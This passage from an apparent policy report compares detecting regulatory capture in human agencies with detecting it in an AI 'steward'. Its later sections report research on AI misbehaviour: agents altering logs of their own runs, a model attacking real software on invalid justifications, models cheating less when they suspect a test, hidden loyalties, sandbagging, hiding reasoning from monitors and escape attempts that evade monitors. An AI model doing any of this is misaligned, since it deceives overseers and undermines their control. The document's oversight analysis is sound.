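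Many scholars have inferred capture from who benefits from a regulation. Stigler recommended this, writing that a regulation's true aims should be deduced from its effects. Carpenter and Moss side with the economist Roger Noll, who warned that this approach carries a "lurking danger of tautology". Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

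Carpenter and Moss give the example of American workplace limits on cotton dust. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had paid to comply. He presumed that they now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. That may be right, but Carpenter and Moss point out that rules also last because American institutions make them hard to change, or because the public likes them.

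Historical records can overturn a diagnosis of capture. Wallach describes the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. Capture theorists attributed it to existing stations that wanted to keep rivals out. Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the sources and found that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that their sets would become obsolete, and amateurs wanted to keep their frequencies. Broadcasters were split, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

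It isn't clear that any case has met the full standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could enter the US market, probably comes closest, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. According to an article in the online magazine ProMarket, there are also no agreed measures of capture and too few qualified auditors who could assess it without bias.

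### One bank, two examiners

The best research design for the second requirement, a demonstrated shift, comes from American banking. State-chartered banks have both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law lets the two alternate, so a state team examines a bank one time and a federal team the next, 12 or 18 months later. Each team rates the bank from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concerns).

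Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used these ratings for 1996 to 2010. An ordinary comparison of state and federal supervision would mislead, because banks choose their charters, and a risky bank may pick the supervisor it expects to be gentler. Under rotation, the calendar decides who comes next, whatever condition the bank is in. The researchers could therefore compare each bank with itself. In simplified form, they estimated

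rating = the bank's usual level + the effect of the quarter + *β* × *F*,

where *F* is 1 for a federal team and 0 for a state team. The first term accounts for everything lasting about the bank, and the second for nationwide ups and downs. That leaves *β* as the difference the examiner makes. For the banks' own health to produce the same result, banks all over the country, on different schedules, would have to weaken before each federal visit and recover before each state one.

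The federal teams were tougher. They made 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to 3 or worse. State teams made 55 per cent of the upgrades, so the average rating got worse under federal teams and partly recovered under state ones. The gap was widest for the rating of a bank's management, which probably depends most on the examiner's judgment. Banks also began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before a federal visit, which if anything would have narrowed the measured gap.

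State regulators' gentler ratings may have done harm. Banks were more likely to become severely distressed if federal teams had rated them more harshly than state teams in the past. A one-standard-deviation increase in that gap was associated with a 40 per cent higher chance of distress. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that state leniency delayed corrections, though they admit that a causal interpretation requires further assumptions.

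### Why leniency isn't yet capture

The study compares one regulator with another, and neither is a measure of the public interest. CSBS (2012), the state supervisors' professional association, raised this objection to an early draft, saying the researchers presumed that the harsher rating was correct. The association had an interest in objecting, but it also had a good example. In November 2008 a federal agency was close to shutting Citigroup's national banks because they were running out of funding, while the bank's official rating for that risk was 3 out of 5. If state and federal examiners miss the same problem, rotating them won't reveal it.

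CSBS also said that the two sides talk to each other throughout, so the examinations aren't really independent. That is a fair point about the process, but cooperation should make the two sets of ratings more alike, and they still differed. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, state regulators also complained that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system.

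Even if the state teams were too lenient, there are several possible reasons. Agarwal and colleagues tested three.

- **Concern for the local economy.** Where unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50 per cent wider. State officials seem to have gone easier on banks when local jobs were at risk.
- **Thin resources.** States that spent less on training, or had fewer experienced examiners, were more lenient.
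- **Corruption and the revolving door.** Measures of a state's corruption didn't predict leniency. Examiners in lenient states were also less likely to move on to jobs in finance, the opposite of what one would expect if they had been earning favours.

The second result is closest to informational capture, since an examiner who doesn't understand a bank's loans may have to accept the bank's account of them. But this is only a guess, because the study didn't observe what examiners were told. The third result is evidence against various forms of bribery, but not much evidence about shared outlook, which can exist without convictions or job moves.

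Agarwal and colleagues also changed their explanation for the gap in ratings, although the basic finding stayed the same and was compatible with both explanations. In their January 2012 draft, they said that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. By April 2013, they reported no support for the corruption hypothesis.

A single lenient examiner is even weaker evidence of capture, because examiners use considerable personal judgment. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) found in *Weighted Noise* that too much discretion adds noise to bank ratings, but that the discretionary rating predicts a bank's later decline better than a simple model based on hard data. They also found that tougher examiners cause banks to cut lending for years, whereas the rotation study detected no such effect on loan growth. If the newer finding is right, a state official who is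 lenient in a recession might be serving the public.

Finally, the design works only for fairly healthy banks. The rotating schedule stops for troubled banks, where leniency could matter most, according to a discussion of newer rotation research at Columbia University's school of public affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2026).

### The traces people leave

Most agencies have no second examiner on a fixed schedule, so investigators rely on evidence officials leave behind. Career moves are the easiest to collect, and Agarwal and colleagues collected them from CVs on a networking website. But career moves are also easy to misread, because a bank might offer an examiner a job as a reward for leniency or because it wants a good examiner. Agarwal and colleagues favored the second explanation for the moves they found.

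Meeting logs, such as those used to count industry contacts with the EPA and the derivatives regulator, show who had access but not what anyone said or whether it changed a decision. A leaked recording can show what was said, but only in meetings that somebody chose to tape, and that person usually already suspected something.

Dissenting staff can provide more evidence, because they know what the alternatives were. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) discusses James Kidney, a lawyer at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who worked on its case against the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Kidney wanted the agency to pursue senior executives, but his colleagues resisted. He warned them by email against adopting the thinking of the people who had sponsored the deals. The head of the investigating team had described defendants in such cases, in his own email, as "good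 people who have done one bad thing".

Kwak calls this email a smoking gun. It shows sympathy for a whole class of defendants, and it was written at the time of the decision, so it isn't an excuse made up afterwards. But Kwak also says he can't judge whether the SEC could have won the broader case. If it couldn't, the lawyers might have made the same choice without that sympathy. The emails became public only because Kidney came forward, about six years after the SEC filed its complaint.

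Kwak again concedes that cultural capture is hard to prove. He writes that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning they have more causes than are needed to explain them. Data on social ties, such as how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children, are also hard to find. An investigator can often show that an official shared the industry's outlook, but showing that the official would have decided differently without it is much harder.

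### An inquiry into a shared outlook

The most thorough way to look for an outlook is to question people throughout an institution after it has failed. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its member countries' economies and is supposed to warn them of danger, but it gave few clear warnings before the financial crisis that began in mid-2007. Its internal watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Office, investigated why and published *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011).

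The evaluators reviewed internal and public documents from 2004 to 2007. They interviewed staff, managers, board members and national officials, and held focus groups and workshops. They checked the sources against one another and dropped unusual views unless they found other evidence for them.

The documents showed that the IMF mostly agreed with the countries it was monitoring. It praised the light regulation of American finance and recommended the American and British approach to other rich countries. In April 2006, shortly before US house prices peaked, it said that a slowing housing market would probably have little effect on the financial system.

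The IMF had heard other views. In spring 2005, one board member warned of "the calm before the storm". That August, Raghuram Rajan, its chief economist, told a conference of central bankers that financial innovation could leave countries more exposed to turmoil. The IMF put his speech on its website, but the evaluators found that the speech had no influence on the work programme.

The interviews helped explain this. Most of the staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would largely discipline themselves. They felt uncomfortable challenging the authorities of rich countries, who had better access to banking data and employed many highly qualified economists. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office called this "perhaps a case of intellectual capture". These authorities were suppliers in this report's sense, since the IMF depended on them for data and much of its understanding of their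 banks.

Several senior staff also said in interviews that they feared strong contrary views could ruin a career. Some authorities openly pressed for softer wording, though American officials apparently did not. Someone who keeps quiet to protect a job hasn't been captured through information. The evaluators found both deference and self-censorship, but could not tell how much of the silence came from each.

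The staff's published reply, IMF (2011), accepted that the institution had failed but disputed the diagnosis. It called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". It said that staff had considered contrary views and had wrongly judged that the mainstream had better evidence. Most financial experts outside the IMF had also missed the crisis.

This objection is strong because, if disinterested outsiders with the same information would also have been reassured, the authorities' influence may have changed little. The evaluators' best answer is that the IMF had ignored or misread data it already held, such as figures on credit growth and household debt. The staff replied that they had lacked crucial figures on banks' hidden exposures and that national supervisors had resisted sharing data. If so, the authorities may have influenced the IMF partly by what they withheld. Neither side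 showed that the authorities had set out to shape the IMF's outlook, so the case would fail Carpenter and Moss's test of intent.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of Run-Up to Crisis* (2011) came out on 9 February 2011, about three and a half years after the crisis began and nearly seven after the earliest reports it criticised. Earlier reviews had pointed out many of the same weaknesses for more than a decade, but their importance became clear only after the crisis. A shared outlook that never led to a disaster might not have prompted an inquiry.

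### How well each form has been shown

The evidence for informational capture in people is much stronger for some forms than for others. A form with weak evidence may still be common, since some forms are harder to test.

The evidence is by far the strongest for misreported measurements. The Gujarat audit trial was a randomised experiment, and the studies of Chinese air monitors and German bank loans came close to that standard. In each case, researchers could compare the reported figure with another measure of the same thing.

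One-sided evidence comes next. The records of EPA rulemaking document lopsided participation, but the step from there to a captured decision remains an inference.

The evidence that a shared outlook affected officials' decisions is weaker. The IMF interviews and the SEC emails are good evidence that officials held such an outlook, but we can't tell from them whether the decisions resulted from it or from fear, honest error or a sound legal judgment.

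Dependence on graders comes last. Leaver's study of electricity regulators is the nearest evidence, and it concerns their reputations rather than their beliefs.

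## What is easier and harder to detect in an AI

Investigators can copy an AI steward, change one thing that it reads, and see whether its decision changes. A human official can't decide a case afresh after deciding it once, so even the American bank study had to compare different examiners, who never have exactly the same knowledge and temperament.

Some of the ways people have detected capture in the past also don't work with an AI. It has no unhappy colleague who might publish its emails, and its developer may refuse to say what it was trained on.

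### A record of everything it read

Unlike an agency's meeting log, a steward's log can include every document it opened, every search it ran and every draft it wrote. If the producer buried the evidence of staggering rats on page 31,000, investigators could check whether the steward reached that page and whether its draft changed afterwards.

The log must also record the steward's exact version, because developers update these systems often. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. He adds that technical advances may eventually make it possible to check the substance of decisions in ways that are impossible with human administrators, though he calls this more speculative.

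Something other than the steward should keep the log of what the steward reads. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter the records of their own runs, although their written reasoning was still readable in those cases. Even a perfect log leaves out whatever the supplier never sent. It can show that the steward read a study, but not whether the study affected its decisions.

### Running the same decision twice

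Investigators can address that last problem with a counterfactual rerun. They start an identical copy of the steward, with no memory of the original case, and give it the same file with one supplier's material removed or replaced.

Suppose the file on the degreasing solvent contains twelve studies, seven of them from the producer. The investigators delete those seven. They also have to delete anything that quotes those studies, such as the application's summary or an outside reviewer's letter. Otherwise the producer's results will still reach the copy.

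They then run both versions many times. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same file may lead to a licence on one run and a refusal on the next. If the steward grants the licence in 14 of 20 runs with the full file and in 9 of 20 without the producer's studies, chance could easily explain the difference. If the figures are 140 of 200 and 90 of 200, chance almost certainly can't. A human official couldn't be tested this way, because they would remember the earlier reviews and wouldn't agree to do 400 of them.

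Suppose the steward sets an emissions limit that averages 60 kilograms a day with the full file and 40 when it is rerun without the producer's studies. The limit clearly depends on those studies, but the rerun doesn't measure capture, which is the gap between 60 and the limit the steward would have set on fair information. That fair limit depends on what a disinterested laboratory would have found.

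| What fair studies would have found | Limit on fair information | Shift in the producer's favour |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the producer's studies | 60 kg | None |
| Somewhat more harm | 40 kg | 20 kg |
| Serious harm | 25 kg | 35 kg |

In the first case there is no capture, and the limit fell to 40 in the rerun only because the steward had less information and became more cautious. In the last case the producer had more influence than the rerun showed. The surest way to tell the cases apart is to add fair studies to the file, but someone has to carry them out first.

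A decision that stays the same when the steward is rerun without the producer's studies is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the studies didn't matter, or that the steward had already learned the producers' view from their textbooks. Suppose the steward allows the looser limit only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that mild liver changes are harmless, and that the seven studies double the odds. A steward that was 90 per cent sure after training on the literature has odds of 9:1 without the studies and 18:1, or about 95 per cent, with them, so it sets the looser limit either way. A steward that started at 50 per cent would reach only 67 per cent with the studies, so it would set the stricter limit either way. The rerun changes neither decision, even though the two stewards set different limits because of what they learned in training.

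Reruns can also miss the influence of suppliers who support each other. If a rival's studies make the same point as the producer's, deleting either set alone may not change the decision, even if deleting both would. There are 1,023 ways to leave out one or more of ten suppliers, and over a million with twenty, so investigators would have to guess which groups to try.

### The same question in another language

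Investigators can look for a slant from training by keeping the evidence the same and changing how they ask the question. Waight and colleagues found the influence of state media partly by comparing models' answers in two languages. Investigators might be able to make a similar comparison with the chemicals steward if the country's producers publish mainly in the national language and independent toxicologists publish mainly in another.

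Suppose the steward is asked the same question in two languages, and calls mild liver changes in rats harmless in 90 per cent of its answers in one and 55 per cent in the other. The biology doesn't depend on the language, so at least one figure must reflect something else, which could be who wrote in that language or a poor translation of "adaptive". The comparison doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. Matching answers wouldn't rule out capture either, since the producers' handbooks may exist in both languages.

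The investigators could also vary the style, wording the question once like a producer's handbook and once like a health charity's leaflet. A bilingual official would notice the repeated question and try to be consistent, but a fresh copy of the steward would not have seen the earlier answer.

### Tracing a belief to its sources

A developer who holds the training text can search it, and might find that 9,000 of 10,000 passages on mild liver changes describe them as harmless and that most of the authors worked for producers. Outsiders can search only open collections, as Waight and colleagues and DFRLab did, because companies generally keep the training data of their commercial models secret. It is easier to find out where a human toxicologist studied and who paid for the course.

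A count doesn't show which passages led to a particular answer. Researchers try to estimate that with influence functions, which ask how the model's answer would change if developers had trained it without a given document. In its usual form, the score is

influence = *g*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(document),

where each *g* is a gradient, a list of how the model's penalty on that text changes as each parameter changes. If the two gradients point the same way, learning from the document also made the answer more likely, and the document scores highly. *H* describes how the average training penalty curves, and dividing by it corrects for parameters that are easier to move than others. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, which for a model with a billion parameters means 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

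In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the approximations find the right documents. They took a grammatical pattern or a fact, removed every training sentence that contained it, and trained one small model on the full text and another on what was left. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, they knew it had done so from the removed sentences. They then checked whether three versions of the method picked out those sentences. On average, the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact.

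The paper also cites earlier results on larger models. In one study, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. In another, a leading method was worse than keyword search at finding documents that stated the fact.

Capture through training would be especially hard to detect. If 9,000 of 10,000 passages describe a liver change as harmless, deleting one of them lowers the share from 90 per cent to 89.999. Each passage has almost no influence alone, although together they determine the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues note that scores based on removing one document at a time tend to miss such group effects. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that repetitive and distracting documents make tracing less accurate, and a technical literature full of stock phrases contains many of both.

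Different training data attribution methods may also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. A producer accused of shaping the steward could look for a method that ranked its own papers low.

A more direct method is to train a second steward without the producers' literature and compare it with the first, much as Waight and colleagues did with copies of a small model. For a large steward, this might cost as much as building the system again.

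### Searching for a hidden aim

In an auditing exercise, one team deliberately gives a model a bad trait, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In the best-known exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to exploit flaws in how its graders scored it and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

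Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and used an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which is close to what a producer would want from a steward. After each investigation, the investigator made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

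It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time when it could only chat with the model. The rate rose to 58 per cent with its best tool, a second AI that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools for inspecting the model's internal workings did less well. They helped somewhat on the easiest models, but on average they made results worse on models with the strongest training against confessing.

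One reason is that investigators can see a clue without understanding it. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into components that people can often label. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder revealed a component for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Similarly, a component for "mild liver change" in the steward would show that it was processing information about livers, but wouldn't reveal that its conclusions were wrong.

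Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The success rate averaged 51.3 per cent across tools for the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents describing its behaviour, and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. Grades work more like the second method. But both kinds of model had a single trait added in a short burst of training, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may make them easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely. An outlook absorbed from a whole literature would be diffuse in this way. The investigator was a fairly small model by current standards, so a stronger one might do better.

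A hidden loyalty is easier to detect when auditors know who would benefit from it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of a model to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Auditors who questioned the models using five standard techniques found nothing when they didn't know which politician to ask about, even if they knew the circumstances. When they knew the politician, the best technique worked in 17 per cent of attempts on one model and less often on the others.

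An auditor of the chemicals steward would at least know whom to suspect. Lamerton and Roger also tested the names of four other politicians. With full knowledge of the trigger, they got loyal behaviour 18 per cent of the time for the right name and 4 to 8 per cent for the others. An auditor could similarly submit the same application under five companies' names. This would expose a preference for one company but not for the whole industry, since all five would benefit equally.

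Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They asked another AI to rate samples of it for signs of trouble. Samples they had planted were 5 of the 7 rated most worrying when planted samples made up an eighth of the set, and 1 of 3 when they made up about 3 per cent. These numbers are tiny, and the planted conversations were alarming to read, unlike a toxicology handbook.

The models in all these exercises had learned to hide something, whereas the steward is trying to serve the public. If an auditor asks it whether mild liver changes are harmless, it will say what it believes, so a probe that looks inside the model for signs of deception would find none. To know that the answer is wrong, the auditor needs a source of toxicology that doesn't trace back to the producers.

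### Reasons that may not be the real ones

A steward can be sincerely mistaken about why it made a decision. People can be too, but an AI produces fluent reasons for every decision, and readers may rely on those reasons too much.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, saw an extreme example in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during one of the institute's security tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often argued, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

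A licensing steward could make the same kind of mistake. When asked in general terms, it might agree that seven studies from one producer are weak evidence. But it might then approve the solvent based on those studies and write that the evidence was "consistent across laboratories".

Models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网's account of AISI's newest tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without showing any working. Earlier models in the test could only do this for problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving content out of their written reasoning when testers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI didn't measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

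Investigators can partly check an AI steward's stated reasons by rerunning its decision, whereas they could only ask a human official again. If the steward writes that study 4 was decisive, investigators can delete it and rerun the decision many times. If the decision stays the same, either the other evidence was enough or the stated reason wasn't the real one.

### When the steward suspects a test

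A rerun or an audit may not show how the steward normally behaves, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, though this doesn't mean that it concluded it was or acted on the possibility. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew that a monitor was watching.

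*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity. It reports that the readings linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for not saying whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

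*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick study that its author calls very tentative, tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version.

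Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern in OpenAI's research. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was about raised the results a lot if the description was correct and lowered them a lot if it was wrong. This may also explain the cheating result, because that extra line hinted at what the test measured.

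An honest steward could give a misleading result by guessing wrong about what is being tested. If investigators remove the producer's studies and leave those numbered 1, 2, 6, 9 and 12, the steward might decide that someone is testing whether it notices missing evidence, and demand the rest before setting any limit. The producer's studies would then look more important than they were. Investigators can reduce this problem by using real past applications and renumbering the remaining studies, but they can't easily be sure that they have removed every hint.

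### One steward and no dissenters

James Kidney's emails at the SEC and Raghuram Rajan's speech at least showed that someone inside had disagreed. A steward may run as a thousand copies, but none of them has the outside training or memory of an earlier scandal that might lead a person to disagree. Developers can order one copy to argue against the rest, and it may find errors of logic, but it will still start from the same beliefs about livers.

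Investigators can also measure disagreement among humans. In an agency of 50 toxicologists, perhaps 15 would dismiss mild liver changes and 35 would not, so similar solvents would receive different limits depending on who handled the file. Someone might notice the inconsistency and ask why. If one AI steward handles every file, similar solvents get similar limits, so that inconsistency doesn't appear.

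An error shared by every copy of the steward should be easier to measure once someone has an outside standard. Suppose a public laboratory retests 20 solvents chosen at random. If 50 officials had set the limits, their different mistakes would partly hide any common slant. If the steward had made the same mistake each time, all 20 limits might be too loose by a similar amount. Once developers have found the error, they can correct it in every copy, whereas an agency would have to persuade 15 people.

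### Whether the checks fail together

No single check is reliable, so a government would want several. Rost argues that even several might not help with a sufficiently capable AI. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target, and appoint someone else. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. But Rost thinks they all depend on the overseers being able to judge the institution's work for themselves, which people take for granted. If an AI is too far ahead of its overseers for that, they can't follow its reasons, evaluate its answers or know when to replace it, so all the checks fail together.

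If three checks each miss capture 20 per cent of the time and their failures are unrelated, all three miss it in 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of cases. If all three fail for the same reason, they miss it in 20 per cent of cases.

AISI's findings give Rost some support. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind them, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than the researchers had expected. Models' written reasoning became less complete, and monitors that saw only a model's actions also did worse. In the least protected of AISI's simulated environments, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs. But monitors still caught nearly all the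 escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

An earlier exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), tested several detection methods side by side. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. A second team had 160 working hours to identify those two without training any of the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

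The methods didn't fail together in Rost's sense. Reading transcripts misled the team, but a probe of the models' internal activity correctly pointed to one guilty model, and training a model on a single correct example exposed the other. The probe also raised false alarms and the training sometimes improved innocent models, so the evidence was contradictory, and the same team had to decide which of the methods' results to believe. This was a small game with models that their makers had trained to fool people, and it doesn't show what would happen with an AI far cleverer than its overseers.

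Rost's argument is weaker for capture than for some other failures, because capture comes from missing or slanted facts rather than from a lack of intelligence. A neighbour who smells solvent on summer nights, or an official reading a sensor that the producer can't reach, can know something the steward doesn't without following its reasoning. Rost suggests restricting such an AI to fields where people can judge it by results, and having several systems check one another. But results can take a long time. If a solvent causes cancer after 20 years, nobody can use hospital records to judge its licence until then.

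Even if people understood a steward perfectly, the checks on it could also fail together because they rely on the same experts. Toxicologists who work for producers might grade the steward, review its reruns and advise the legislators who question it. All three checks would then miss the same problems, and the chance of them all failing would be closer to 20 per cent than 0.8 per cent.

### The four routes compared

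Using an AI as the steward helps investigators most when they examine the documents it reads while deciding, because they can remove a document and rerun the decision. It helps much less when they check measurements. If investigators changed a plant's reported release from 20 kilograms to 40 and the steward tightened the limit, they would know that the figure affects the decision, but they would still need a sensor or an honest auditor to learn whether the plant really released 20 kilograms.

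Capture through grades falls in between. A human regulator's wish for approval leaves few records, but a developer can keep every grade. Suppose 60 per cent of the graders work for producers, and 70 per cent of those prefer the answer that calls swollen livers harmless, compared with 45 per cent of the other graders. Overall, 60 per cent of graders then prefer it. As before, a steward that began evenly divided would give that answer 88 per cent of the time after strong feedback training (*β* = 5). The same formula gives 27 per cent if only the other graders' preferences are counted. A developer could estimate this from the records without retraining anything, if someone had noted who employed each grader. The estimate would show that the steward's answer depends on the producers' graders, but not that those graders are wrong, since they might conceivably be the better toxicologists.

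| Route | In a human institution | In an AI steward | Where detection is easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents read when deciding | Records show who had access, but seldom what changed the decision | Logs show what the steward read, and reruns show what it depended on | The AI, by a wide margin. Neither reveals evidence that a supplier never disclosed |
| Measurements | Investigators need a second, independent measurement | They need the same second measurement, though the AI can compare reports faster | About equal, because the false figure arises outside the decision-maker |
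| Grades | The wish for a good reputation leaves few traces, and nobody can remove it to see what changes | Developers can recalculate scores or retrain without some graders | The AI, if the developer keeps the marks and the graders' employers. A slant shared by all the graders stays hidden |
| Training sources | Investigators can look up an official's education, interview staff and hear dissenters, but can't isolate the effect on a decision | Investigators can question copies in many ways, but tracing is unreliable, training data is often secret and no copy learned elsewhere | The AI for a developer with the data and money to retrain it. Probably the human institution for outsiders |

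## Safeguards and what they cost

A rerun can show that the steward's limit depends on a producer's studies, but only a fair study can reveal whether those studies misled the steward. The most direct safeguard is to give the steward a way to get fair studies, through a public laboratory, its own sensors and a budget for inspections. This protects it against selective evidence and false measurements. It may also correct a slant from training, because a new result can contradict a textbook the steward learned from. However, the steward might dismiss a single odd result as a mistake.

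Human agencies seem to benefit from having their own scientists. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, reports Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's finding that three US agencies concerned with public health had kept some independence from the industries they regulate and had developed their own scientific expertise. The bureau that oversees gun dealers was far less independent. The four agencies differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove that expertise was the reason, but the explanation is plausible.

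A public laboratory couldn't retest everything, but a small random sample would reveal a widespread problem. If producers had hidden bad results for 10 per cent of 1,000 substances, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The sample would leave the other 970 substances unexamined and do little to deter producers. A firm that made $1 million by hiding a result, with a 3 per cent chance of a retest, would still profit on average unless the fine was more than about $32 million.

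The steward would now depend on the laboratory, which would itself depend on whoever set its budget and trained its staff. If its toxicologists had trained at the producers' companies and hoped to return, they might interpret a swollen liver as the producers do. Moss and Carpenter cite Nolan McCarty's advice that agencies in complex fields should create careers outside the industry for key staff.

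### Paying people to disagree

Someone also has to decide which tests to run, and it is hard to check how thoroughly a researcher has looked. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that a decision-maker can do better by hiring two people with opposite aims than by hiring one impartial investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the reasoning in a simple model where the decision-maker can see the evidence but can't prove its quality to a court, so a contract can tie a researcher's pay only to the decision.

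Suppose the steward can tighten an emissions limit, loosen it or leave it alone. One search might find evidence of harm, and another might find evidence that the limit is needlessly costly. Each search costs $10,000 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the limit stays where it is, just as if both had failed.

A single researcher who earns a bonus whenever the limit changes will collect it 40 per cent of the time with one search and 48 per cent of the time with two. Because the second search adds so little, she will plan to do both only if the bonus is at least $125,000. At that level, she earns $60,000 on average for $20,000 of work. If she can search one side at a time, she will stop at her first success, because further evidence could only lose her the bonus.

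Now suppose one researcher gets a bonus only if the limit tightens, and another only if it loosens. Each earns the bonus 24 per cent of the time so, on average, a bonus of about $41,700 is enough to cover each one's costs, and the total bill falls to $20,000.

The producer already pays for one of these advocates, so the government would mainly need to fund the other. That advocate would have no reason to keep quiet about vapour drifting into nearby houses, whereas two rival solvent makers might both do so. An AI could argue the case cheaply, but if it had learned toxicology from the same literature as the steward, it would need money for tests far more than skill in argument.

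Using opposed advocates also has drawbacks. Beniers and colleagues show that when both sides search over two rounds, one side may give up once the other has found something. The decision-maker can prevent this by also paying when nothing changes, but then it overpays. Letting one side go first and setting the other's pay afterwards reduces the overpayment, but leads to a slower decision or less searching.

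The model also assumes that researchers can't forge or hide evidence. A toxicologist with $41,700 at stake has a reason to do both, and an opponent might not catch it.

A devil's advocate inside the agency is a milder version of the same idea. Kwak has suggested that agencies appoint independent people to argue contrary views. This targets a shared outlook, so it should help most with a slant that comes from training texts or grades. A doctor who treats solvent workers might be a much better advocate than a copy of the steward. However, colleagues may learn to ignore someone whose job is to object to everything.

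### Limits on suppliers and help for their opponents

Wagner would make suppliers sort more of their own information. She proposes page limits on submissions, proof that the data are reliable, and a log of every contact with the agency, including those before it publishes a proposal. She quotes a trade association whose dispute with the EPA had produced about a foot and a half of documents. The association had to fit its case into 100 pages for the appeal court, and it admitted that on many of the points it dropped "we were just whining".

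An AI steward could read even a very long submission, so page limits would mainly help the people who have to respond to the producer. Page limits could also worsen selective reporting by giving the producer an excuse to omit unfavorable data, such as observations of staggering rats. Limiting the length of the argument but requiring all the data would be safer.

Wagner also proposes helping weaker parties take part, with subsidies or with prizes for the best comments on behalf of the public. She says subsidies should go to obscure technical rules, because campaign groups already take part in the famous ones. Under her proposal, courts would defer to an agency when all sides had taken part and review its rule much more strictly when one side had dominated, by a ratio of perhaps four to one or even 25 to one. A steward could calculate this ratio automatically. But Wagner admits that a group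 might hold back its comments to win a stricter review later, and a producer could fund friendly residents to make the record look balanced.

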